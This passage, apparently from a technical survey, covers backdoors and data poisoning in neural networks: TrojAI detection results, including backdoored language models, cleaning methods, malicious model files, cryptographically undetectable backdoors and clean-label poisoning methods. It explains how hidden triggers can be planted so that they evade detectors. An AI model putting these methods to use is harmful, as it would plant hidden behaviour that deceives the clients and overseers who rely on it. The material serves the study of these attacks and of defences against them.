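Reese and colleagues call trigger search arguably the most successful approach in the programme. They report each detector's AUC, which is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. These are the best results for trigger search:

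| Networks under test | Models in each test set | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, 2020–2021 | 100 to 288 | 0.91 to 0.93 |
| Image classifiers, 2022 | 216 | 0.86 |
| Text models for sentiment, names, questions and summaries, 2021–2022 | 360 to 504 | 0.92 to 0.95 |
| Object detectors, 2022–2023 | 144 and 185 | 0.96 and 0.93 |
| Agents that navigate a simple grid, 2023 | 238 and 296 | 1.00 |
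| Detectors of Android malware, 2023 | 120 | 0.99 |
| Classifiers of network traffic, 2024 | 48 | 0.71 |
| Large language models, 2024 | 12 | 1.00 |

The object detectors are the closest to Gu and colleagues' road-sign network. Existing trigger-search tools, including Neural Cleanse, needed about 50 hours per detector when the rules allowed ten minutes, because a detector examines many boxes in each picture and the trigger could affect any of them. A team at Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts cut this to a few hundred seconds by concentrating on the most suspicious pairs of classes and boxes. The team also had to compare how confident the models were, because a search could find patches that fooled detectors without backdoors more than half of the time, and the patterns it recovered from real backdoors often worked only 50% to 70% of the time.

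These results depended on conditions that a real client may not have. The teams had practice models made much like the test models, and the backdoors usually worked very reliably. When the evaluators ran detectors from one image round on models from another, several did much worse, though at least one team's later detectors transferred better. Detectors were also sensitive to ordinary training choices, such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. Methods that worked on images often failed on text until their makers substantially reworked them.

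Methods that analyse only the weights were fast and did best on small models when a good set of reference models was available. They did worse on larger networks, where a backdoor changes too small a share of the weights to stand out statistically.

The winning method, BAIT, achieved the perfect score on language models, even though Reese and colleagues warn that large language models make traditional detection methods obsolete. The test set held only 12 models, and each backdoor made the model produce a fixed piece of text. BAIT searched for this text instead of the trigger. It tried every possible first token (a word or part of a word) after a range of ordinary prompts and looked for cases where the model then continued with the same words almost regardless of the prompt. This works well when the attacker wants one particular sentence, but there may be no fixed text to find if he wants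 a general change in behaviour, such as less secure program code.

Less reliable backdoors were also harder to detect in language models. Four detectors that had ranked the official models perfectly varied widely in accuracy on 12 models whose triggers worked less than 95% of the time, and the worst detector did little better than guessing. But on models that answer questions about a text, the typical AUC fell by less than 0.05.

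The evaluators had more success when they already knew the trigger. For 40 language models, they trained simple classifiers on the internal values after each layer to recognise when a backdoor was active. The median AUC of the best classifier for each backdoor was 0.993, and the signal was usually clear by the fourth or fifth of 32 layers. Much like the road-sign network with its trigger neurons, these models showed strong internal signs of the backdoor, but a client would need triggered examples to train the classifiers.

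Some clean models also behaved as if they had backdoors. For instance, a network may learn that a grassy background means "cow", and an attacker could exploit that shortcut even though nobody planted it. Reese and colleagues call such shortcuts natural trojans and report that false positives remained a problem throughout the programme.

About half of the models in the competition had backdoors. False positives would matter far more where backdoors are rare. Suppose one in 1,000 models on a public site has a backdoor, and a detector catches 90% of backdoored models but wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. Among 1,000 models, it would flag about 100 clean ones and probably the backdoored one, so about 99% of its alarms would be false. The detector could still help a client choose models to inspect more closely, but a flag alone would hardly justify rejecting a supplier.

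A trainer who knows how the client searches for backdoors has a further advantage. One TrojAI team showed that an attacker can shape a backdoor during training so that the usual searches tend to miss it. The 2022 proof by Goldwasser and colleagues limits what any efficient test can detect.

### Repairing a suspect network

Since detection is unreliable, a client might prefer to clean every model she receives. In its last year, TrojAI tested this too, and scored each method by its fidelity:

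$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{before}}}.$$

ASR is the attack success rate. For a model without a backdoor, only the accuracy ratio counts, so a method loses points if it makes that model less accurate.

On street-sign classifiers, simple pruning reached a fidelity of 0.52. Triggers still worked 24% of the time, and pruning left networks from honest trainers with an accuracy of only 51%. A client who pruned every model as a precaution would therefore make the models from honest suppliers much less accurate. This is a poor result for a method that looks so well suited to BadNets, though more refined pruning can do better.

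A filter that screens inputs while the model is in use did better, with a fidelity of 0.79. It has an advantage over any test done before the network is accepted, because the attacker must eventually show the trigger to the network. It compared the network's internal values for each new image with those for 300 clean images, and rejected images that looked suspicious. Its designers at the research institute SRI had trained it on 288 other street-sign networks, half of them with backdoors. A related version corrected the internal values instead of rejecting the image and scored above 0.9. However, the share of triggers that still worked rose from about 18% to 29% when the reference images came from a different source.

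Other teams retrained the suspect network. One method trains it on randomly labelled images until it loses both its normal task and the backdoor, then retrains it on the normal task with a small set of correctly labelled images. Reese and colleagues consider such methods promising, but they conclude that complete removal remains unsolved and that a client cannot be certain a repaired model is clean. They advise organisations to combine checks on the origin of data and models with filtering and continuous monitoring during use.

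### Malicious files on public model hubs

Public model hubs have long outgrown the 39 entries of the Caffe Model Zoo, and people have found malicious uploads on them. The documented cases mostly involve malicious code in model files, a different threat from a backdoor in the weights. Many models are stored as pickle files, a Python format for saving data. A pickle file can contain instructions that run when someone loads it, so an attacker can take over the client's computer before the network classifies any images.

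*PickleBall* (2025), which proposes a safer way of loading these files, cites a report by the security company JFrog on malicious Hugging Face models aimed at data scientists. The report's title mentions a "silent backdoor", but there "backdoor" means hidden access to a computer. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) describes a detector that monitors what a model file does when it runs. Its makers found four samples of real malware and reported them to Hugging Face's security team.

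Code of this sort is easier to find than a backdoor in the weights, because loading a list of numbers should not open a network connection or start another program. A client can also avoid most of the danger from such code by choosing a format such as Safetensors, which stores only the weights and no instructions to run. But the format does not protect against a backdoor in the weights, and a file that passes every malware scan may contain exactly the network that Gu and colleagues trained. The two threats can also overlap. *PickleBall* cites a report on an exploit called Sleepy Pickle, in which code in the file tampers with the model as it loads.

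The publicly known cases of backdoors in a model's weights are mainly demonstrations. In one, PoisonGPT, researchers showed how an attacker could get people to download a tampered language model by using a name that resembles a trusted publisher's. Researchers at the security company Wiz gained access to other customers' models through flaws in Hugging Face's platform, and Reese and colleagues note that an attacker could have used such access to modify the models. When TrojAI's researchers ran their detectors on models from public repositories, they found no coordinated attack on widely used systems. Reese and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that hidden triggers were not being seen in the wild.

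Nobody has reported a case, but the searches so far could easily have missed one. They relied on detectors that were trained on laboratory backdoors and did not always work on unfamiliar models. Ordinary users would be unlikely to notice a backdoor either.

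## The 2022 proof that a trainer can hide a backdoor from its client

TrojAI's detectors missed some backdoors. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, for some networks, even better detectors will not find the backdoor unless someone also breaks cryptography that specialists consider secure. In their example, a dishonest company called Snoogle trains the bank's loan classifier, which takes a customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount. Snoogle secretly sells applicants changes to these details, which can be as small as different last digits in the requested amount.

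Goldwasser and colleagues wanted to know whether any test that the bank could run would reveal this service.

### What "undetectable" means

Their definition uses three algorithms. Train is the honest training method that the client expects. It takes labelled examples and returns a classifier $h$ that answers $+1$ or $-1$, for instance "approve" or "refuse". Backdoor is the dishonest trainer's replacement for Train, and returns a classifier $\tilde h$ together with a secret key $bk$. Activate takes an input $x$ and the key and returns an altered input $x'$ such that

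$$\lVert x - x' \rVert \le \gamma \quad \text{and} \quad \tilde h(x') = -\tilde h(x),$$

where $\gamma$ limits the size of the change. Snoogle's service amounts to running Activate on a customer's application.

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the classifiers that Backdoor returns from those that Train returns. Let $A$ be any efficient test that outputs 1 when it suspects a backdoor. The difference

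$$\left| \Pr[A(\tilde h) = 1] - \Pr[A(h) = 1] \right|$$

must then be negligible. "Efficient" means that the test's running time grows no faster than a fixed power of a security parameter $n$, which plays much the same role as the length of a cryptographic key. "Negligible" means that the difference eventually shrinks faster than one over any power of $n$. Cryptographers call this computational indistinguishability and hold modern encryption to the same standard. A test with unlimited computing time might still succeed.

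The strength of this guarantee depends on what the client can examine. Under black-box undetectability, her test for a backdoor fails if she can only choose inputs and observe the answers. Under white-box undetectability, it fails even if she has the architecture, all the weights and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues also define a much weaker version for a client who sees only averages, such as the expected error, which is about what a held-out test gives her.

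An undetectable backdoor cannot noticeably reduce clean accuracy, because the client could then detect it by measuring accuracy. The road-sign network with the bomb trigger, which lost 12 points on speed-limit signs, would not meet the definition.

Snoogle also wants to prevent customers from reselling the trick. A backdoor is non-replicable if seeing many inputs before and after activation does not help anyone produce a new activated input. The formal definition requires that an attacker who can request such pairs have at most a negligible advantage over one who has only the network. The comparison is necessary because most networks also have ordinary adversarial examples, which anyone can look for.

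### A backdoor that opens with a digital signature

Goldwasser and colleagues begin with a simple checksum. The trainer picks $n$ secret bits and adds a component to the network that calculates $n$ bits from each input. The component overrides the network's answer only if all $n$ bits match the secret. Someone who knows the secret can make any input match by changing at most $n$ of its numbers, plus one more to choose the answer. Any given input matches by accident with probability $2^{-n}$. If $n$ is 128, a client who tried a billion inputs a second for ten billion years would have about a one in a trillion chance of finding a match.

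However, anyone who reads the network's weights can find the secret and use the backdoor. To prevent this, the trainer replaces the checksum with a digital signature, which relies on a private signing key and a public verification key. The holder of the signing key can sign any message, and anyone with the verification key can check the signature. Without the signing key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing valid signatures for many others.

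The altered network treats its input as a message $w$, a bit $y$ for the desired answer and a stretch $\sigma$ where a signature could go:

$$\tilde h(w, y, \sigma) = \begin{cases} (-1)^y & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } (w, y), \\ h(w, y, \sigma) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The network contains the verification key, and Snoogle keeps the signing key. To activate the backdoor for an application, Snoogle signs the application and writes the signature over the application's least important digits. On every input without a valid signature, the altered network gives the same answer as the original.

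Any input on which the two networks differ must contain a valid signature, so an efficient way for the bank to find one would also be an efficient way to forge signatures. This holds however the bank chooses its queries and analyses the answers. Reading the weights doesn't help either, because the network contains only the public key. The scheme should also defeat trigger search, because each application needs its own signature. There is no single pattern to reconstruct, and finding even one working input would require forging a signature.

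The proof works for every training method and assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to invert, and much of modern cryptography already depends on their existence.

A client who inspects the network's weights may well recognise the part that checks signatures, though nobody can trigger the backdoor without the signing key. If the client fixes the architecture, as in the arrangement that Gu and colleagues described, the signature checker might not even fit. Goldwasser and colleagues outline a version with a shallow checker that looks more like an ordinary network, but they don't prove that it would pass inspection.

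The input must also be large enough to hold the signature. Widely used short signatures are 512 bits long, so a photograph can hold one in its low-order digits, but a loan form with five fields may not be able to. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a trial on image classifiers in which the signature check ran alongside the original network. The attack worked, but handling the signatures required a lot of computation.

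### A backdoor in the random numbers

For a client who inspects everything, Goldwasser and colleagues turn to a simpler kind of network called random Fourier features. Its one hidden layer calculates $m$ features of the input $x$,

$$\phi_i(x) = \cos\left(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\right),$$

where $\langle g_i, x\rangle$ is the sum of the inputs multiplied by the weights $g_i$. The trainer draws these weights from a normal distribution, draws the shifts $b_i$ at random between 0 and 1, and never changes either. He trains only the last layer, which gives each feature a weight $w_i$ and answers with the sign of $\sum_i w_i \phi_i(x)$.

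The dishonest trainer follows this method faithfully on the client's own data. He changes only the source of the random weights. His weights look normally distributed, but for each of them $\langle g_i, bk\rangle$ is extremely close to a whole number plus one half, where $bk$ is his secret key. To activate an input, he adds the key to it. Each cosine's argument then shifts by almost exactly an odd multiple of $\pi$, which reverses the cosine's sign:

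$$\cos\left(2\pi(\langle g_i, x + bk\rangle + b_i)\right) \approx -\cos\left(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\right).$$

Because every feature changes sign, their weighted sum does too, and the classifier gives the opposite answer. This happens whatever weights the last layer has learned, as long as the original sum was not too close to zero. The key can be sparse, in which case activating the backdoor changes only a small share of a long input.

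A client who could recognise the tampered weights would have solved Continuous Learning With Errors, the problem of telling such weights from normally distributed ones. Earlier work showed that the problem is at least as hard as finding approximately shortest vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe that even quantum computers cannot find such vectors efficiently, and they base new encryption standards on that belief. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for networks with one random hidden layer of ReLUs, a common component that replaces negative numbers with zero. That proof assumes that sparse principal component analysis is hard, which means finding, in noisy data, a faint direction that involves only a few of the variables.

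Unlike the signature backdoor, this one is easy to copy. A customer can find the key by subtracting his old application from his new one, and can then give it to anyone else.

Cryptographers have long worried about tampering with random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues recall Dual EC DRBG, a random-number generator that NIST had standardised and in which researchers found a backdoor. In the paper's setting, a bank could supervise the data and the training code and still receive a backdoored classifier if it did not check where the random numbers came from.

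### What this means for robustness certificates

If a training method produced networks with no adversarial examples within some distance, a dishonest trainer could still add the signature backdoor to one of them. Every input would then have a nearby version that reverses the network's answer, so the network's true robust accuracy would be zero. But a client who ran a suite of attacks on the original and backdoored networks should measure the same robust accuracy for each, because none of the attacks can forge a signature.

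A robustness certificate is meant to provide stronger assurance than a suite of attacks, because it guarantees that no permitted change to an input alters the network's answer. A certifier that is never wrong must reject every backdoored network. If it is also efficient, it must reject nearly all honest networks from the same training method, since otherwise it could be used to tell the two kinds apart. Goldwasser and colleagues consider this a major obstacle to certifying robustness and note that it applies even to robust training methods that nobody has invented yet.

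How serious the obstacle is depends on how much access the certifier has to the network. If the certifier can only query the network, the result covers every training method. If the certifier has the weights, the 2022 proofs cover only networks with one random hidden layer, though they allow any method of training the last layer, including methods designed for certified robustness. A certifier with the weights of a signature-backdoored network could reject it because it contains a signature checker. The client can also avoid the problem by certifying a network she trained herself.

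### How much the proofs cover

Few people would now choose a random-features network for a demanding task. Training a modern deep network changes all of its weights, so a pattern in the starting values might not survive. Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept and leave open whether it would. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes the same limitation and adds that a detector can compare random-features weights with the known distribution they should follow, but has no such natural standard for a trained deep network.

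*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends the result to general networks. It assumes that even an honest trainer obfuscates the finished network before delivery, converting it into an equivalent one that is very hard to understand. A trainer might do this to protect trade secrets or private training data. If the obfuscation meets a standard called indistinguishability obfuscation, a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor that no efficient test will find, even with access to all the weights.

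| Result | Networks covered | What the client can examine | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any | Outputs only | One-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random Fourier features | One random hidden layer of cosines | Everything | Lattice problems are hard, even for quantum computers |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random ReLU network | One random hidden layer of ReLUs | Everything | Sparse principal component analysis is hard |
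| Kalavasis and colleagues | Any, if the trainer normally obfuscates it | Everything | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist |

The last result does not apply if the client refuses obfuscated networks, which seems a reasonable rule for a bank. Indistinguishability obfuscation still requires too much computation for practical use, and Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical.

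Bogdanov and colleagues (2026) prove a result for a class of deep networks using a stronger, statistical notion of undetectability. The honest and backdoored networks have almost the same probability distribution, so even unlimited computing power would not help a detector tell them apart. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) reports a working version of the 2022 construction, and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) claims an extension to modern networks.

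None of these papers disputes the original proofs, but they differ over how much the proofs matter for networks people use. The 2022 paper does not settle that question for an ordinary deep network whose weights the client can read. It does show that such a client cannot rely on a general-purpose detector, because a detector that works for all training methods would have to work for random features too.

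### Further training and added noise

The signature version of the backdoor remains even if the client tries to break it by training the network a little more on her own data. Her data contain no valid signatures, so the signature checker rejects every input, and in most natural designs a small change to its weights has no effect on the error. Gradient-based training changes a weight only if that would alter the error, so it leaves the checker as it was.

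Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that a trainer can make any network immune to such training. He puts three copies of the network side by side and adds a final unit that takes a majority vote. Changing any single weight affects at most one copy, so the vote stays the same, every gradient is zero and training changes nothing. This makes the network about three times as large. A client fine-tuning it for a new task would surely notice that training had no effect, so the subtler signature version seems the more realistic danger. Whether the random-features backdoor can survive further training is an open question.

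Another option is to add noise whenever the network is in use. Instead of trusting the answer for $x$, the client adds random noise to $x$ many times and averages the answers. If the outputs lie between $-1$ and $1$ and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ in each input number, the averaged classifier $s$ satisfies

$$|s(x) - s(x')| \le \frac{e\sqrt{2}}{\sigma}\,\lVert x - x' \rVert.$$

This holds for every network, even one trained maliciously, so a change much smaller than $\sigma$ can no longer reverse the answer. But the noise also blurs legitimate differences between inputs. If the correct output changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance and the inputs are spread evenly over some region, the average error increases by up to $2L\sigma\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of values in each input.

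Goldwasser and colleagues call the method extremely efficient because the number of evaluations does not grow with the size of the network. By their formula, though, a client who wants to estimate the average to within 0.1 with 99% confidence still needs about 1,060 evaluations for each application. The guarantee can also be weak at realistic sizes. In their worked example, a classifier with an average error of 0.05 would need about nine billion input numbers before the guarantee limited the effect to a quarter of a point when one of them changed from 0 to 1. Noise may work better in practice than this bound suggests, but a trainer who expects the client to use it can plan for larger changes to the input.

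A classifier's answers can also be consistent but wrong. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) imagine a tax office whose fraud classifier contains a secret blacklist of people to audit. The classifier's trainer can corrupt the answers for all inputs near a blacklisted person's tax return, so averaging the answers over those inputs gives the same wrong answer.

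### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues propose cleaning a network without first deciding whether it has a backdoor. They compare this to washing hands, which removes invisible germs and does no harm if there are none.

The idea comes from work in the 1980s on correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo $N$ but gives a wrong answer for 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To calculate $x + y$, a user picks a random number $u$, uses the program to compute $x + u$ and $y - u$, and then uses it to add the two results. The $u$ cancels out. Each calculation looks random, so the program is usually right, even if it always gets $x + y$ wrong when given it directly. The user repeats this with fresh random numbers and takes the most common result.

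A similar method works for a network when the true answer is close to a linear function of the input. To find the answer for an input $x^*$, the client picks two random points on a line through $x^*$, runs the network on both and extrapolates linearly from the outputs to $x^*$. She repeats this and takes the median. She chooses the points so that each one, taken alone, looks like a random input, because a network with good average accuracy must be right on most random inputs. The method needs no labelled examples, and the number of queries does not depend on the input's dimension, whereas training a new linear model would require a number of examples at least proportional to that dimension.

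This method loses accuracy because extending the line magnifies errors roughly in proportion to the number of input variables. For the cleaned answer to be accurate to within $\delta$, the basic theorem requires the network to be accurate to within $\delta/20n$ on most inputs, where $n$ is now the number of input variables. With 100 variables and a tolerance of 0.1, the network must be accurate to within 0.00005. A refined version reduces this loss if the noise in the true labels is harmless. The paper also gives methods for polynomials and for some functions of yes-or-no inputs, such as shallow decision trees.

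All of these guarantees require the true answers to have a simple form that the client knows or assumes. The linear method also requires inputs spread evenly over a known region, which is unlikely for loan applications. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call their results preliminary, but the results assume nothing about the network except its average accuracy, which the client can measure.

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), Christiano, Hilton and colleagues studied how hard it is to defend against a backdoor when the attacker's method has to work for a randomly chosen trigger. If neither side has limits on computing time, defending is exactly as hard as learning the task from scratch. With realistic limits, defending can be easier than learning, but it is impossible for classes of functions rich enough to support obfuscation.

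### Proof that training followed the rules

The client could require proof that the trainer carried out the agreed training, instead of examining the finished network. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that such a proof must cover the random numbers used in training, since their second backdoor tampers only with these. The client can supply the numbers, or the trainer can prove that he sampled them correctly. Several servers can also generate them jointly with a coin-flipping protocol, which is safe if at least one server is honest.

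The trainer has to do far more work to produce the proof than to train the network. Even with faster computers, the client would still need an agreed procedure to check the trainer against. She has one if she is only renting computing power, but if she hired him because she doesn't know how to train a network, he chooses the procedure.

The simplest check is to rerun the training and compare the results. This needs as much computing power as the first run, access to the data and weights, and hardware that gives the same results each time. Another approach is to record the run and check parts of it. *VeriLoRA* (2025) describes an early system, VeriML, in which the trainer commits to the network's intermediate states and later proves that randomly chosen steps were correct. Sampling catches widespread cheating but can miss a single bad step. A client who checks 100 of 10,000 steps has a 1%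 chance of checking the one where the trainer cheated. She would have to check the starting random numbers every time.

A zero-knowledge proof can cover every training step while keeping the weights and data secret. The trainer first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the data and weights without revealing them, and then proves that each step followed from the one before. The client can check the proof with very little computation. The secrecy will matter to a trainer with a private dataset, though perhaps not to a client who receives the weights anyway.

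### Progress by 2025 and 2026

*zkDL* (2023) reported proofs in under a second per training step for an eight-layer network with 10 million weights. Other systems of similar size take much longer. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, collected these costs, and added their own:

| System | Network | Weights | What the proof covers | Time to produce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkPoT | Logistic regression | 1,000 | The training run | 600 s, plus 3,690 s for the commitment |
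| ZKAudit | MobileNet v2, for images | 3.5 million | One training step | 328 s |
| Kaizen | VGG-11, for images | 10.1 million | One training step | 882 s, plus 218 s for the commitment |
| zkLLMPoT | Language models | 1.1 to 1.5 billion | One evaluation of the finished model | 41 to 59 s, plus 138 to 206 s for the commitment |

At Kaizen's rate, proving a run of 10,000 steps would take about 102 days for a network that is tiny by current standards. The figures for zkDL and Kaizen are hard to compare because the networks differ and Kaizen also combines its steps into one compact proof. Liang and colleagues think that proving the full training of a language model would take too much computation to be practical.

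Fine-tuning is easier to prove. Developers often leave a large model's weights unchanged and train only an adapter, a small set of additional weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) calls this the natural starting point for proofs of training, because so little of the model changes. *VeriLoRA* claims the first zero-knowledge proof for LoRA, a common type of adapter. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 16.8 seconds of proving per step for a small adapter and 31.2 seconds for one twice as large. At those rates, proving 10,000 steps would take about two days for the smaller adapter and three and a half days for the larger one. A laptop could check the final 4.1-megabyte proof in under a fifth of a second.

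A client can probably afford such a proof for a valuable model, but the proof covers only the fine-tuning. If the publisher of the underlying model planted a backdoor, the trainer can fine-tune the model exactly as agreed, prove that he did so, and deliver a model that still contains the backdoor.

Liang and colleagues avoid the computation needed to prove training by having the trainer prove a test result instead. The trainer commits to the weights, an auditor then chooses the test texts, and the trainer proves how well the committed model performs on them. Because the proof leaves out the training steps, it is feasible for much larger models, taking an estimated 131 seconds for 13 billion weights. These times are sums of measurements on separate parts of the calculation, so a complete system might be slower. The trainer can't adapt the weights to the test or report a false score, but the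 check is still a held-out test, so a model with a rare trigger would pass with a true score. Liang and colleagues caution against reading their certificate as a general guarantee of safety.

Even a complete proof of training shows only that the trainer ran the declared method on the committed dataset. If a dishonest trainer adds triggered images to the data, the client can catch him by comparing his commitment with one for the dataset she sent. But if the poisoned images were already in her dataset, the commitments match. An honest trainer would then follow the agreed method with properly drawn random numbers, produce a valid proof and unknowingly return a backdoored network.

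## Correctly labelled training images with imperceptible changes

A client who gathers images from many contributors can have people review them, and reviewers would probably catch the poison in BadNets, because a stop sign labelled as a speed limit is plainly wrong. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker changes the pixels slightly and leaves every label correct, so he needs no control over the labelling. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) points out that he could post the images online and wait for a crawler to collect them.

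The mathematics behind these attacks comes from work on simpler classifiers. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, treated poisoning as an optimisation problem. They trained a classifier on 100 images to tell two handwritten digits apart, then searched for the extra training image that would do the most damage. In their examples, a single poisoned image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. This was not clean-label poisoning, because the search started from a digit with the wrong label. A held-out test would also have shown the rise in errors.

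An attacker who wants one particular mistake faces a similar problem with two levels. He chooses small changes $\Delta_i$ to some of the training images $x_i$ so that the network $F$ gives his target image $x^t$ the wrong label $y^{\text{adv}}$:

$$\min_{\Delta}\; L\big(F(x^t,\theta(\Delta)),\,y^{\text{adv}}\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta(\Delta) \in \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(F(x_i+\Delta_i,\theta),\,y_i\big).$$

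The right-hand side is the client's honest training, which finds weights $\theta$ that fit the images and their correct labels $y_i$. To solve the problem exactly, the attacker would have to work out how each pixel affects the final weights through every step of training. This takes too much computation for a deep network, so the published attacks use shortcuts.

### Feature collision

Shafahi and colleagues' shortcut uses the network's internal representation of an image, meaning the values $f(x)$ that the last layer turns into a label. Suppose the attacker wants the network to call a certain fish a dog. He starts from a base image $b$, an ordinary photograph of a dog, and searches for a poison image

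$$p = \arg\min_{x}\; \lVert f(x) - f(t)\rVert^2 + \beta\,\lVert x - b\rVert^2,$$

where $t$ is the photograph of the fish. The first term pulls the poison towards the fish in the internal representation. The second keeps it close to the dog in pixels, and $\beta$ sets the balance. A reviewer sees a dog and approves the label "dog". During training, the last layer has to learn that this point in the representation means "dog", and the fish lies almost on the same point.

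Poisoning with correctly labelled images works best when the client freezes the feature-extracting layers and trains only the last one. Shafahi and colleagues tested this attack on a network pretrained on ImageNet, using 900 images of dogs and 900 of fish as training data. They repeated it for each of 1,099 test images, adding one poison image each time, and every attempt succeeded. The network's median confidence in the wrong answer was 99.6%. Accuracy on the test images was 99.5% before poisoning and fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points, never by more than 0.4.

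The attack's 100% success rate depends on the set-up. The last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and was trained on only 1,801 images, so it could fit every image, including the poison. Shafahi and colleagues say that an attacker cannot generally expect to succeed every time.

A single poison image did not work when Shafahi and colleagues retrained all the layers of a small CIFAR-10 network. The early layers adapted and moved the poison back among the other images of its class, while the target stayed where it was. To prevent this, they blended a faint copy of the target into each base image, at up to 30% opacity, and used many different base images. With 50 poison images, about 0.1% of the training set, the network classified a chosen bird as a dog in about 60% of trials. The success rate was 70% for airplanes that were difficult for the original network to classify. The network had a test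 accuracy of 74.5% without poison, and they report no noticeable loss from the attack. They started from pretrained weights, so these results do not cover a client who trains from scratch.

The attacker also had to know the weights of the client's feature extractor. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu et al., 2019) tried to remove this requirement by surrounding the target with several poison images in feature space. A network that labels all the poison images "dog" should then label the target "dog" too.

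### Gradient matching

*MetaPoison* (2020) reports the first successful clean-label poisoning of deep networks trained from scratch. Its method approximates the two-level problem by simulating a few steps of the client's training. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) estimates that poisoning ImageNet this way would take one graphics processor over 500 days, while its own method took less than four hours.

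Training changes the weights in whichever direction reduces the error on the current images, and the gradient gives that direction. If the attacker could add the target image with the wrong label, learning it would push the weights towards the mistake he wants. A reviewer might notice that label, so he alters correctly labelled images until learning them pushes the weights in nearly the same direction. He minimises

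$$1 - \frac{\langle g_t, g_p\rangle}{\lVert g_t\rVert\,\lVert g_p\rVert},$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient for the target with its wrong label and $g_p$ is the sum of the gradients for the poison images with their correct labels. The expression is 0 when the two point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles.

Geiping and colleagues prove that if the client's gradients stay sufficiently aligned with the attacker's and the client's training steps are small enough, every step also makes the wrong answer more likely. The attacker can arrange this alignment for only one set of weights, taken from an already trained network. Whether the alignment lasts through a whole training run has to be tested by experiment, and it did last in the run they measured.

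On ImageNet, the attack changed pixel values by at most 8 steps out of 255. With 0.05% of the training images poisoned, about 640 of 1.28 million, it succeeded in 80% of trials on ResNet-18, a common image network. The trials covered only ten targets, each with one trained network, so the true success rate could be quite different.

The poison rate also makes the attack look easier than it is. All the poison images come from the class that the attacker wants as the wrong answer, and no ImageNet class has more than 1,300 training images. To make the network classify an otter as a Labrador, the attacker would have to control about half of the Labrador images. That would be difficult for a popular subject, though a few contributors might well supply half of the images of a rare one.

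An attacker does not need all of his images to reach the client. When Geiping and colleagues randomly removed half of the training data, clean and poisoned alike, the attack still worked in all five runs, and with 70% removed it worked in three of five. They also uploaded a poisoned ImageNet to Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains a network without revealing its design. In this test they allowed larger changes, up to 32 steps per pixel value. In five runs with one target, the wrong label was always among the network's top five answers but came first only once. These networks scored 69% on clean validation images.

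The attack succeeds less often as the attacker picks more targets. At a poison rate of 1% on CIFAR-10, the success rate was 90% for one target and 36% per target for four targets.

### One wrong answer in a test of thousands

In the CIFAR-10 experiments with one target, held-out accuracy was about 92.2% without poison and 92.1% with it. That difference is well within the sampling error of a test on 10,000 images, so a client could not tell the poisoned network from the clean one by its accuracy.

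As with a rare trigger, the intended mistake would add at most one error to the test, and normally the target would not be among the test images. Geiping and colleagues give the example of an attacker who wants a luggage scanner to classify his suitcase as safe. The client has no photograph of that suitcase. The attacker doesn't have to alter it later, so a filter that looks for triggers or adversarial changes in new inputs would find nothing.

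### Backdoors with correct labels

Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, wanted to plant a trigger that would work on any image, using training images that would pass review. They first showed how easily a client can find the poisoned images in an ordinary backdoor attack. They put 100 mislabelled images containing a trigger among CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, then used a separate classifier, trained on 1,024 trusted images, to rank the training set by how badly each label fitted. About 20 of the 300 worst-fitting images were poisoned, whereas 300 random images would contain fewer than one on average.

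Simply adding the trigger to correctly labelled images of birds does not create a useful backdoor. The network can already recognise the birds from their shape, so it tends not to learn the trigger. Even when a quarter of the images in the target class carried the trigger, the attack succeeded more than 50% of the time for only one of the ten classes.

Turner and colleagues therefore made the birds harder to recognise before adding the trigger. They either used an image generator to shift each bird slightly towards another class or, more effectively, turned each picture into an adversarial example for a separate network. The picture still looked like a bird, but its usual features now suggested a different class, so the trigger became the easiest way to predict the label. When they showed the trained network the same images without the trigger, it misclassified them, which confirms that it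 relied on the trigger.

With 75 such images, or 0.15% of the training set, the attack success rate was above 50% for half of the classes. A second version used a much fainter trigger, repeated in all four corners so that it would survive the random cropping and flipping common in training, and needed at least 300 images, or 0.6%. The attacker can still use a bold trigger after training, which raised the success rate to nearly 100% wherever the faint one had worked more than 20% of the time. Test accuracy stayed at 92% for networks trained with cropping and flipping and at 87% for those trained without them, except when every image in the target class was poisoned.

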